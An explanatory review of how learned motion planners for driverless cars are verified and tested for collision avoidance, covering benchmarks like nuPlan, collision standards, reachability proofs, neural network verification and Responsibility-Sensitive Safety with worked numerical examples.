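# How learned motion planners for autonomous vehicles are verified and tested for collision avoidance in crowded traffic

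## What a learned motion planner does and what it means to call it safe

A motion planner is the part of a driverless car's software that chooses the car's trajectory, meaning its path and its timing along that path, for the next few seconds. For decades engineers wrote planners by hand, as rules and optimization problems. Many newer planners are neural networks trained on recorded driving or in simulation, and others combine a network with hand-written rules. Using a network makes safety harder to show. A reviewer can read a rule such as "stay two seconds behind the car ahead" and work out when it fails, but nobody can read the numbers inside a network that way. Crowded traffic makes safety harder still to show because other drivers respond to what the car does.

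Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, divide planning into three layers. Route planning picks the roads, behavior planning decides whether to follow, yield or change lanes, and trajectory planning works out the exact motion. The lower two layers handle most collision avoidance. They find that developers who use learning in real cars tend to confine it to the upper layers and keep a conventional method underneath as a safety layer.

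### One planning cycle

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) presents a simple planner called PDM-Closed. Its inputs are the position, heading and speed of every detected road user and a map that stores lanes as connected centerlines. The planner searches the map for the lanes that lead to the destination. It then makes a crude traffic forecast by assuming that all road users keep their current speed and heading for eight seconds.

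Next it generates fifteen candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle (the car whose planner is being examined). Each combines one of five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with one of three lateral positions (on the centerline or a meter to either side). It simulates four seconds of each candidate in 0.1-second steps, including the small tracking errors that the car's controller will introduce. It scores the results for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even the best one leads to a collision within two seconds, it switches to an emergency braking maneuver.

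A controller turns the chosen trajectory into steering and acceleration or braking. About a tenth of a second later, new detections arrive and the process repeats, so the car drives only the start of each eight-second plan. One bad plan may therefore do no harm if the next one corrects it, but a small error that recurs in every cycle can put the car off the road.

### Rule-based, learned and hybrid planners

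PDM-Closed is rule-based, and the rule at its core is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000 to describe congested traffic. It gives a car's acceleration from its speed v and its gap s to the vehicle ahead:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, δ an exponent (usually 4) and s* the desired gap. The desired gap is a minimum distance, plus a time headway multiplied by speed, plus a term that grows when the car is closing in on the one ahead. In the original calibration the minimum distance is 2 m and the headway 1.5 seconds, so a car at 10 m/s behind another at the same speed has a desired gap of 17 m. At that gap it roughly holds its speed. If another car cuts in and leaves 5 m, the formula's last term jumps to about 11.6, which produces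 emergency braking of about 7.7 m/s².

Many simulators also use the same formula to move the other cars. *Towards learning-based planning*, by Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), presents nuPlan, a planning benchmark that the company Motional built from 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. It uses the formula both as a planner and to move the simulated cars, each of which follows the center of its lane and reacts to whatever is in front. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements. The paper concedes that an IDM planner may have an unfair advantage among IDM traffic. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that such traffic is predictable and cooperative, which makes any planner look better than it is.

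PDM-Open, a learned planner that Dauner and colleagues built alongside PDM-Closed, is a small network with two hidden layers. It takes in the next 120 m of centerline and the ego vehicle's own motion over the past two seconds, and outputs the car's positions over the next eight seconds. It receives no information about other vehicles. Most learned planners take in far more. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys end-to-end systems that start from camera images or laser scans, some of which output steering and throttle directly. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes direct learned policies as fast and compact, but lists limited generalization and limited safety guarantees among their weaknesses.

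Hybrid planners aim to combine the strengths of rule-based and learned planners, but a safety reviewer cannot tell from the label "hybrid" alone whether the network ever affects how the car drives. In the hybrid that Distelzweig and colleagues propose, a rule-based planner of the PDM kind drives as long as at least one of its candidate trajectories scores above zero. When every candidate would collide, leave the road or make no progress, the planner turns to a learned policy, simulates the policy's top-ranked actions for one second each and executes the best. In PDM-Hybrid, from the team behind PDM-Closed, the network adjusts only the part of the trajectory beyond two seconds. The simulator's controller ignores that part, so the car makes the same maneuvers with or without the network.

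### How training works

Imitation learning trains a network on many recorded situations, adjusting it until its output is close to what the human driver did. PDM-Open learned from about 177,000 such samples. Human drivers rarely supply examples of recovering from a network's mistakes, so once the network drifts a little from the human path, it meets situations that its training data hardly covers, makes larger errors and drifts further. Researchers call this problem covariate shift. Guan and colleagues describe the usual remedies, such as adding artificial disturbances to the training data so that it includes some recoveries.

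Reinforcement learning trains a policy without human examples. The policy acts in a simulator, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward actions that raised it. Distelzweig and colleagues rewarded their policies for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and reaching the goal, and trained them by self-play, in which one network drives every car in the scene. Reinforcement learning exposes a policy to the results of its own errors, but the policy also adapts to the traffic it trained with. The self-play policies did not transfer well to traffic that behaved differently, which is a serious problem for a car that will have to merge among unfamiliar drivers.

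### Why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree

An open-loop test compares planned trajectories with recorded driving and never executes them. In a closed-loop test, the planner's decisions move the ego vehicle and so change what it faces next. Dauner and colleagues found on nuPlan that one planner can predict human driving better than another and still drive worse. PDM-Open scored 86 out of 100 in open loop and 54 in closed loop with reactive traffic, whereas a plain IDM planner scored 38 and 77.

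In one scene from their paper, the IDM planner picks a different lane from the human driver's, which ruins its open-loop score, and then drives down that lane without trouble. PDM-Open picks the human's lane, but after half a second of driving on its own output it is already extrapolating its own errors, and it ends up off the road. The open-loop test could not reveal this failure because it returns the car to the human's position before every plan. It also penalizes a path for differing from the human's, even if the path is safer.

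Small errors can add up over a route. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe a planner that drives slightly too slowly. It loses perhaps 2% of one sub-score over four seconds, but over a whole route it misses a green light, waits out the red, collects penalties for slowness and runs out of time. They offer this as a plausible mechanism and have not tested it directly. Their comparison of seven planners is consistent with it, since UniAD had the smallest displacement error from recorded driving but the second-lowest closed-loop score. Seven planners is a small sample, though, and newer open-loop scores that check for collisions and progress track closed-loop results much better.

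Recorded road users also make a test less realistic because they don't react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle squeezes in front of a recorded car, that car stays on its recorded path, and the maneuver can look harmless even though a real driver would have to brake or swerve. Closed-loop tests have the same problem when they replay recorded traffic. nuPlan offers one version with replayed cars and another with IDM cars. Dauner and colleagues call the replayed cars excessively aggressive, because they ignore the ego vehicle, and the IDM cars unrealistically passive.

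### Three standards for a collision

Each of these tests needs a rule for what counts as a failure, and at least three such rules are in use. The simplest counts any contact as a failure. Almost nobody holds a planner to this rule, because other drivers can cause collisions. *REFINE* (2022) points out that someone can run into a parked car. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), from the robotaxi company, lists eight collisions, seven of them simulated, in which another vehicle changed lanes into a Waymo car that was stopped or traveling straight at or below the speed limit.

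Most researchers therefore count only at-fault collisions, those that a test's rules attribute to the ego vehicle, but the rules differ. In nuPlan, a planner loses points for hitting a stopped vehicle, a vehicle in front, or one in the next lane while changing lanes, but not for being hit from behind or while stopped. *REFINE*, which presents a planning method with a mathematical safety guarantee, defines a car as not at fault if it is stopped or never touches anything while moving.

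The third standard is no collision that a competent driver could have avoided. This is close to the legal requirement. In June 2026, the United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require driving that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). That requirement covers overall performance, but applying it to a single crash means asking what such a driver would have done.

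A worked example shows how the standards differ. The ego vehicle is moving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) in a dense merge when a car at the same speed cuts in 5 m ahead and brakes at 6 m/s². Another car follows 6 m behind, and the neighboring lanes are full. The ego vehicle brakes equally hard after 0.3 seconds. When two cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the gap between them shrinks by the speed times the follower's delay, so the ego vehicle loses 3 m and stops 2 m short of the car in front. The driver behind takes 1 second to respond and so needs a gap of 10 m, but has only 6 m. Gentler braking by the ego vehicle would give that driver at most the 2 m left in front, which is not enough, so some contact is by now certain.

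So the planner fails the no-contact standard whatever it does. Under nuPlan's rule it passes, because the other car hit it from behind. Under the definition in *REFINE* it fails, because the impact comes 1.5 seconds after the ego vehicle starts braking, when it is still rolling at 1 m/s. If the following car were 7.5 m back instead of 6 m, the impact would come about a tenth of a second after the ego vehicle had stopped, and the planner would pass under the same definition. That change in the gap is unlikely to reflect any difference in the planner's quality.

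Judging the planner against a competent driver can give a different result from nuPlan's at-fault rule. With a one-second reaction time, this driver would have hit the car in front, so the planner did better than the human from the moment of the cut-in. But a good driver might also have noticed the other car edging over and eased off two seconds earlier, avoiding the emergency. By that standard, a planner that held its speed fails, even though it passes under nuPlan's rule. Conversely, a planner that took 0.6 seconds to brake would lose 6 m and hit the car in front, which is an at-fault collision in nuPlan, although the human would have hit it harder. Neither standard is always stricter, and the result of the competent-driver comparison depends heavily on the reaction time and foresight assumed for the driver.

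The example also shows a risk in scoring by fault alone. nuPlan's rule doesn't penalize a planner for braking hard when another vehicle is close behind. Testing with IDM traffic may not reveal this behavior either, because the IDM formula has no reaction delay. The simulated follower starts braking almost at once, so the collision may never occur.

### Guarantees, estimates and the rule of three

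Claims that a planner meets one of these standards come in two forms. The first is a guarantee, which is true whenever its assumptions hold. The guarantee in *REFINE* assumes, among other things, that the tires never reach the limit of their grip. On black ice that assumption is false, so the guarantee gives no protection, even though the proof is still correct. To evaluate a guarantee, one has to examine how often its assumptions fail in real traffic.

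An estimate is a measured rate with an error margin. Closed-loop scores are noisy estimates. Wang and colleagues report that the same planner's score on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short simulated routes, varies by about 5 points out of 100 with different random seeds. Most published scores come from a single run.

A perfect result also has an error margin. If a planner fails each route independently with probability p, the chance of n clean routes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n when n is large, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 220 clean routes, the bound is about 1.4% per route. At that rate, a car driving twenty such routes a day would fail about twice a week. Lowering the bound to one failure in 100,000 routes would take about 300,000 clean routes.

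Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the driving of interest. Bench2Drive's 220 routes may not be independent. They cover 44 types of scenario (a specified road layout, set of road users and sequence of behavior), an average of five routes per type, and a planner that handles one type badly may well fail all the routes of that type.

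### Two meanings of "timeout"

Test reports use "timeout" for two unrelated events. One is a route timeout, in which the vehicle fails to finish its route in the allowed time. Too much caution alone can cause this. A car that never finds a gap it will accept can wait at a merge until time runs out, without colliding with anyone. Bench2Drive penalizes a route timeout by multiplying the route's score by 0.7.

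A planner misses a deadline when, within a planning cycle, its plan arrives after the controller needs it. At ten cycles a second, the planner has 100 milliseconds to produce each plan. Dauner and colleagues measured 91 milliseconds for PDM-Closed and 172 milliseconds for an early version of PDM-Hybrid, which would miss every such deadline on the same computer. That version still won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. A simulator can pause until a plan is ready, but a real car at 10 m/s travels another meter every tenth of a second. A table that merges the two kinds of timeout could therefore count a harmless wait together with a car that has no current plan.

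### Four views on how to show safety

Researchers and developers take four main positions on which evidence should carry the most weight. Some want proof, before the car drives, that the planner will cause no collisions under stated assumptions. They often seek this proof by computing reachable sets, which contain all the states a vehicle could be in at a given time. Others would leave the network unproven and use a safety filter to check every plan during driving and change any action that would take the car out of a safe set of states. A third group relies on simulated traffic, which can expose a planner to thousands of dangerous scenes without risking injury. A fourth gives the most weight to physical driving on test tracks and public roads, because only physical driving involves real tires, sensors and other drivers.

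Most developers combine these approaches, and regulators have begun to insist on it. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the new UN regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing, a documented safety case and continued monitoring once the vehicles are on the road.

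## The case for proving a planner safe before it drives

The best reason to prove a planner safe is that testing can miss rare failures. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, simulated a drone following a 100-step path past an obstacle. The drone collided seven times in a million random runs. At that rate, a test of 10,000 runs would have about a 93% chance of showing no collisions.

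A proof covers every state in a stated set, including the unlikely ones. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer argued in *Safe AI for CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or physical machines controlled by software) that a designer cannot ignore a disturbance with only a 5% probability, because it may well happen on a long enough drive.

### Reachable sets

Suppose that at step k a vehicle's state x (its position, heading and speed) lies somewhere in a set X. A controller π chooses an action, a disturbance w from a bounded set W pushes the vehicle about, and the vehicle model f gives the next state. The reachable set at the next step is

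R = { f(x, π(x), w) : x in X, w in W }

Repeating the calculation gives a reachable set for each later step. If none of these sets touches an obstacle, the vehicle cannot collide during those steps, provided that X, W and f are right.

Computing the exact reachable set is intractable when the controller is a neural network, so tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. The vehicle is safe if this larger set misses the obstacle, but if the set touches the obstacle, the result is inconclusive because the overlap may be a false alarm. In the drone example, the computed set overlapped the obstacle, and the seven collisions confirm that the danger was real.

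False alarms are common because the bounds tend to widen. For example, a car may be up to 1 m to either side of its lane center, so its offset x lies in [−1, 1]. A network with two neurons steers it halfway back to the center at each step. The neurons output h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and the network outputs the correction u = −0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂. The new offset, x + u, always equals x/2. After ten steps the car is within 1 mm of the center.

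Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound this, passes the endpoints through one operation at a time. With x in [−1, 1], each neuron's output lies in [0, 1], so u lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and x + u in [−1.5, 1.5]. The bound grows even though the car moves toward the center, because the calculation allows x = 1 together with u = 0.5, a combination the network never produces. Each further step multiplies the width by 1.5, and after ten steps the bound reaches 58 m to either side.

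Better tools keep track of how the output depends on the input. A widely used method called CROWN bounds the network's output between two linear functions of its input. Here it can show that u is within 0.25 of −0.5x, so the new offset is within 0.25 of 0.5x and must lie in [−0.75, 0.75]. The bound now shrinks at each step, reaching about 6 cm to either side after ten steps, which is useful but still nearly 60 times too wide.

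The same widening occurs with a simulated drone under a network controller. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) compared a bound on the drone's motion with a densely sampled estimate. The bound's median volume was 1.9 times the estimate over the basic horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the second figure to 6.2. These figures exclude the runs in which the bound became infinite, which were 42% of the total before splitting and 24% after. Computation time is less of an obstacle than it was. The paper's tool took 0.2 seconds to bound two seconds of flight for six coupled drones with 72 state variables between them.

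### Why large planners are out of reach

According to Nath and colleagues, this method can verify network controllers with up to a few hundred neurons. Generative planners, which produce varied trajectories, often have millions of parameters. When Nath and colleagues tried to bound a planner of about 750 neurons directly, the computed set grew without limit, although the actual trajectories stayed close together.

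Network size only partly explains the limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the test problems in an annual contest for verification tools. One involves an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it concerns a single pass through the network from a narrow range of inputs, in some cases a change to one pixel. The contest's networks for certifying control systems have between 275 and about 4,000 parameters. A controller's output changes its own next input, so any slack in one step's bound carries into the next.

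Checking even a single pass can be slow. The same contest includes 45 collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 300 neurons. In the original work on these networks, checking one property took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. Tools have improved a great deal since, but in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem.

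### Verifying the loop around the planner

Nath and colleagues avoid the limit by using the planner's output as a reference and verifying only the much smaller network that drives the vehicle.

They first sample a trajectory from the planner, which is a fixed list of points to follow. A generative planner is not constrained by the vehicle's physical limits, so the vehicle may be unable to follow these points.

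They also train a tracking controller. It takes the differences between the vehicle's current state and the next few reference points, and outputs the control action. Training penalizes distance from the reference and any breach of the vehicle's limits. The same controller tracks many references, including some from planners not used in its training. It can be tiny, often two hidden layers of eight neurons each, because it only corrects local errors while the planner chooses the route.

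The verification step chains 100 steps of the controller and vehicle model into one calculation. The starting state and the disturbance at each step can each vary within a box. The reference is a constant, so the calculation leaves out the planner's millions of parameters. A tool based on CROWN then bounds the whole chain at once, which avoids some of the overestimation that builds up when each step starts from a new box. A reference passes if every reachable set stays clear of the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal region.

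References that pass go into a library, and the rest are discarded. During operation, the planner produces a new trajectory, and the software tracks the closest one in the library instead. The large network still influences which trajectory the vehicle follows, but only among the certified ones.

A larger library matches the planner more closely. If a fraction p of the planner's samples are certifiable and close enough to the trajectory it has just proposed, then ln(1/α)/p samples give at least a 1 − α chance that the library contains a close match. For p = 5% and a 95% chance, that is 60 samples. This result assumes a vehicle model without disturbances, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on it.

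### What the method achieved

The experiments covered four kinds of planner. A neural ODE learns a velocity field and follows it from the starting point. Diffusion and flow-matching models turn random noise into a trajectory. The fourth was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model that produced waypoints from an image and a written request without having been trained for the task.

In one test, a simulated drone flew in a vertical plane around an obstacle. Of 126 diffusion plans, 78.5% were safe when the drone executed them directly and 94.4% when the tracking controller followed them. For 108 flow-matching plans, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5%. Tracking Gemini's plans on a simulated ground robot was safe in only 16% of 50 trials. In all three cases, the library method certified the whole starting set as safe. Part of that gain comes from discarding plans the method cannot certify,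 which works only if at least one plan passes.

Nath and colleagues also tried a learned barrier function, a common safeguard. A barrier function assigns each state a number that is negative when the state is unsafe, and a filter overrides any action that would push the number below zero. The override is reliable only if the function meets a mathematical condition at every state, but training usually enforces the condition only at sampled states. With this safeguard, only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated ground-robot runs stayed safe. The new method certified the same task as fully safe. This comparison covers one baseline on one task, so it is weak evidence about learned barrier functions in general, but it is a good reason to check a learned safeguard before accepting it.

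Each certificate took one to two minutes to compute for the ground robot and the planar drone, and 36 minutes for a drone flying in three dimensions. That is far too long for a planning cycle, so the certificates must be computed before the vehicle sets off. Checking stored sets against a new arrangement of obstacles took 0.12 seconds.

The hardware was a small differential-drive robot, which steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds. It followed Gemini's plans among food items used as obstacles, and it stayed inside its computed sets in both demonstrations. The test was very different from driving in traffic because nothing else in the scene was moving.

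If its assumptions hold, the certificate applies to every starting state in the box and every sequence of disturbances within the stated range. It covers 100 steps, which is 5 or 10 seconds depending on the vehicle.

### Certificates with a probability attached

Other researchers accept a small probability of error to handle more complicated systems. Many of them start from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which assigns each state a value whose sign shows whether the vehicle can stay safe from there. The computation required grows so steeply with the number of state variables that researchers often train a neural network to approximate the values. Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, warns that the learned values may not match how safe the learned policy is.

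A common remedy is to estimate the error and leave a margin for it. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses test examples to find an error bound δ. Subtracting δ from every learned value shrinks the safe set, and fewer than a chosen fraction ε of the remaining states should be unsafe. Tabbara also uses conformal prediction. Nath and colleagues note that the technique requires new cases to resemble the test examples statistically, and that data from a vehicle under feedback control often do not.

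Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use a different sampling method on a simulated drone race. They draw pairs of nearby starting states, apply the learned policy's actions to both, and record how far apart the two flights drift. The largest drift becomes a safety margin, and they certify a state if its predicted flight reaches the target safely with that margin to spare. The required number of samples is

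N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

where ε is the tolerated violation rate, β is the chance that the samples mislead, and d is the number of quantities to estimate, here one. With ε = 10% and β = 0.1%, N is about 158.

The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, at most 10% of all sampled states are both certified and unsafe. This is weaker than a 10% limit on failures within the certified region. If that region contained only a fifth of the sampled states, half of those states could be unsafe without breaking the bound. A second certificate, which the software computes in flight for a small ball of states, limits failures to 10% within that ball. Both rates refer to states drawn at random for verification. Smith and colleagues note that neither bounds failures in flight, where the drone's own decisions determine which states it meets.

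A 10% failure rate would be far too high for a car. Smith and colleagues chose it because a lower rate would have needed more samples than they could process in flight. By the same formula, one failure in 100,000 would take about 1.6 million samples. Processing that many may be feasible before a drive, but it would not reduce the mismatch between the states sampled and the states encountered.

### Proofs with no time limit

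A safety certificate that covers only a few seconds of driving is poorly suited to a car that drives for hours. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out that the safety of adaptive cruise control should not depend on trip length. Their solution builds on an older approach in which engineers use proof-checking software to help prove theorems about vehicle controllers.

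Fulton and Platzer give a simple example. A car at position p approaches a stationary obstacle at o with speed v. It can accelerate at up to A or brake at B, a disturbance can add up to D to its acceleration, and it makes a new decision at least every T seconds. It may accelerate only if

o − p > vT + (A + D)T²/2 + (v + (A + D)T)² / (2(B − D))

The first two terms on the right are the distance the car could cover before its next decision. The last term is the braking distance from the higher speed it would have reached by then. With v = 10 m/s, A = 2 m/s², B = 6 m/s², D = 1 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the car may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 11.6 m away.

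If a car has room to brake now and obeys the rule, it will still have room at its next decision. The same reasoning applies at every later decision, so the proof has no time limit. The proof doesn't depend on why the car accelerates, so it still holds when a learned policy chooses freely among the permitted actions.

Teuber and colleagues go further and prove that a given network always stays within such a rule. They take a set of permitted actions already proved safe and use a verification tool to check that the network picks a permitted action in every relevant state. This needs only one pass through the network, so the bounds cannot widen from step to step. They applied the method to cruise control, steering and aircraft collision avoidance. For aircraft, the method proved some scenarios safe and, in the unsafe ones, listed every region of states in which the network could go wrong.

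These certificates hold with certainty and for unlimited time, but someone must first work out which actions are safe. That is fairly easy for a single lane with one obstacle, but much harder for a dense merge, where the safe action depends on what several other drivers do next.

### Testing the premises

A safety proof for a car applies to a mathematical model of the car. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) compute reachable sets for a car and the vehicles around it using a bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one and suits fairly low speeds. They give every vehicle the same tire stiffness and a mass of 1,500 kg, which doesn't fit a loaded truck. A designer can keep a proof valid by widening the disturbance range to cover the model's error, but only physical tests can establish how large that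 error is. In some experiments the vehicle model is itself a trained network, so the proof describes that network's behavior.

The starting state is another weak point. For the planar drone, Nath and colleagues allowed the starting position to vary by 15 cm in each direction but assumed they knew the tilt and all the velocities exactly. No car's sensors are that precise. A wider range of starting states would allow for ordinary measurement error but loosen the bounds. It would not help with a cyclist the detector misses. Fulton and Platzer describe the formal specification of correct perception as an open problem.

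In crowded traffic, the hardest assumption to defend in a safety proof is how other people will move. Fan and colleagues let each surrounding vehicle accelerate and steer in any way within fixed limits. Suppose a car ahead is moving at 10 m/s and could brake or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Its possible positions span 3 m after one second and 27 m after three, even before adding its length or any steering. With a few such cars nearby, stopping can be the only plan that is provably safe, and sometimes no plan is. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that approximate reachable sets often overestimate risk and make driving too cautious. They train a network to compute the sets faster, but it might leave out states that the vehicle can reach, in which case the result is no longer a proof.

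Assuming narrower limits on how other vehicles behave makes a planner easier to prove safe, but real traffic is less likely to stay within those limits. In the cruise-control example that Teuber and colleagues use, the car in front holds a constant speed. A network proven safe under that assumption could still hit a car that brakes.

Finally, the verification software itself has to be correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a verdict very close to the boundary can depend on the machine. To discourage false proofs, the contest gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. A small safety margin would probably compensate for rounding, but not for a programming bug.

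Supporters of proof can accept all of this. Fulton and Platzer argue that a proof eliminates whole classes of failure at the design stage, which leaves less for tests to find, but they don't expect it to replace testing. Under the braking rule above, even a badly trained policy cannot accelerate into a stationary obstacle as long as the model's assumptions hold. Testers can spend their time on what the model leaves out, such as ice or missed detections. If the car hits a stationary obstacle anyway, investigators have a short list of assumptions to check.

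This is a good argument for proving the safety of components whose task an engineer can specify, such as a tracking controller or an emergency brake. It is much weaker for the whole planner, because none of these methods has certified a large learned planner among drivers who react to it, and a safety certificate that covers only stationary obstacles removes little of the risk of merging in dense traffic.

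## The case for checking every plan during driving

Checking a single plan is far easier than proving that a planner will never produce a bad one. Each plan covers one road layout, a handful of nearby vehicles and a few seconds of driving. A short rule-based program can check the plan before the car executes it, even if the planner is a network with millions of parameters. If the program also always keeps a safe alternative ready, engineers need to trust only the checker and its assumptions, not the network.

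Engineers call this arrangement a simplex architecture, and Hasuo (2022) describes its three parts in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. An advanced controller drives for comfort and progress, while a simpler baseline controller does little except keep the car safe. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when the situation becomes critical and switches back afterward. Only the decision module and the baseline controller need a proof. The simplex architecture is a type of safety filter, a class of methods that Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) survey in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*.

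Checking every plan during driving is attractive because developers often retrain learned planners. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that changing one line of planning code can introduce a new failure, so earlier test mileage no longer counts as evidence. A proof about the checker still holds after such a change because it doesn't depend on the planner. The checker also examines scenes as the car meets them, so developers don't have to list them all in advance.

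### A safe following distance

The best-known rules for such a checker are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. The central rule requires a car to stay far enough behind the one ahead to stop in time if that car brakes hard. It extends the braking rule for stationary obstacles to a moving car.

Suppose a follower drives at speed v_r behind a leader driving at v_f. In the RSS worst case, the leader suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking that the rule allows for. The follower may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b or harder.

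The leader stops after v_f²/(2B). The follower covers v_rρ + aρ²/2 during the response time, reaches a speed of v_r + aρ, and then needs (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) to stop. The gap must make up the difference:

d_min = v_rρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

This calculation compares only the places where the cars stop, so the proof must also show that they don't collide before then. RSS assumes that b is smaller than B. If the cars ever reach the same speed, the leader is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. If the follower could brake harder than the leader, the gap might be smallest while both cars were moving, and the formula would need another case.

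For example, two cars are travelling one behind the other at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 7.9 m before braking, reaches 16.5 m/s and needs another 34.0 m to stop, a total of 41.9 m. The leader stops in 14.1 m, so the safe distance between them is the difference, about 27.8 m.

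A one-second gap at this speed is only 15 m, so in the worst case the follower would hit the leader. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* compares the rule with the usual advice to new drivers to leave two to three seconds, which at this speed means 30 to 45 m. The IDM formula, which many rule-based planners use, gives a desired gap of 24.5 m here. A checker with these RSS settings could therefore intervene when a planner is following at an ordinary distance.

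Most of the 27.8 m comes from the assumption that the follower brakes gently. If the follower were also assumed to brake at 8 m/s², 10.8 m would be enough. Each additional tenth of a second of response time adds about 3 m. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, use this effect of response time to decide when a car may let a remote server plan for it. Their software allows this freely only while the surrounding gaps are safe at the server's longer response time.

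The value chosen for B determines how much the guarantee covers. If the leader in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops almost 3 m sooner, and a follower that brakes at only 4 m/s² hits it at about 17 km/h. Raising B protects against this but lengthens every gap. If B were unlimited, the follower would have to treat every leader as already stopped and, in this example, keep a gap of 41.9 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to settle on reasonable values.

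When the gap falls below d_min, the situation counts as dangerous under RSS, and the follower must make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. Then it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and is still too close, it must stay stopped.

The safe distance allows for this behavior, so a car that begins its proper response as soon as the gap becomes too short cannot hit the leader. Each dangerous episode ends with a safe gap or a stopped car, so this argument, like the one for the braking rule, holds however long the car drives. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms it with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. The proof also covers code generated from the model. The paper runs this code in simulation, with monitors that check whether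 the simulated cars' motion matches the model.

RSS also defines a similar safe distance for sideways movement. Cars in adjacent lanes can safely drive side by side, so RSS counts a situation as dangerous only when both the lengthwise and sideways distances are too short. When several cars are nearby, the software calculates a limit on its own car's acceleration for each of them and applies the strictest.

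The proof also depends on other people behaving reasonably. A car surrounded by vehicles on a busy highway cannot stop them from steering into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore adopt an at-fault standard, under which the car must never cause a collision. Their principles are that a driver must not hit the car in front or cut in recklessly, must be cautious where visibility is poor, and must treat right of way as something that others give. The driver must also avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another. Hasuo compares these principles to a contract, in which the proof for each car depends on the others following them.

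### A fallback behind every plan

Someone has to derive and prove an RSS rule for each type of scene, and Hasuo acknowledges that the number of types is huge. Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* presents a more general check, which computes a fallback for whatever scene the car is in.

The planner first produces an intended trajectory, usually based on what other road users will most likely do. The checker then computes a set-based prediction, which contains every area that each road user could legally occupy at each moment. For example, the prediction covers a car ahead braking as hard as possible or changing lanes.

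Like the reachable sets of Fan and colleagues, these areas soon overlap almost any useful plan. Pek and Althoff use only the beginning of each plan to avoid rejecting all such plans. Their software looks for the last point on the intended trajectory from which the car could still escape. From there it plans a "fail-safe trajectory", on which the car brakes or swerves to stay clear of every predicted area. The car may follow the plan up to that point only if the software finds such a trajectory. In most cycles the car doesn't reach the fail-safe trajectory, because a new plan with its own fail-safe trajectory arrives first.

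The fallback must end in what Pek and Althoff call an invariably safe state, one from which the car can remain safe indefinitely. Examples are standing still in a suitable place and following another car at a safe distance. A fallback that only avoids collisions until it ends can still lead to a crash, for example if it ends after five seconds with the car moving at 10 m/s just behind a stopped truck.

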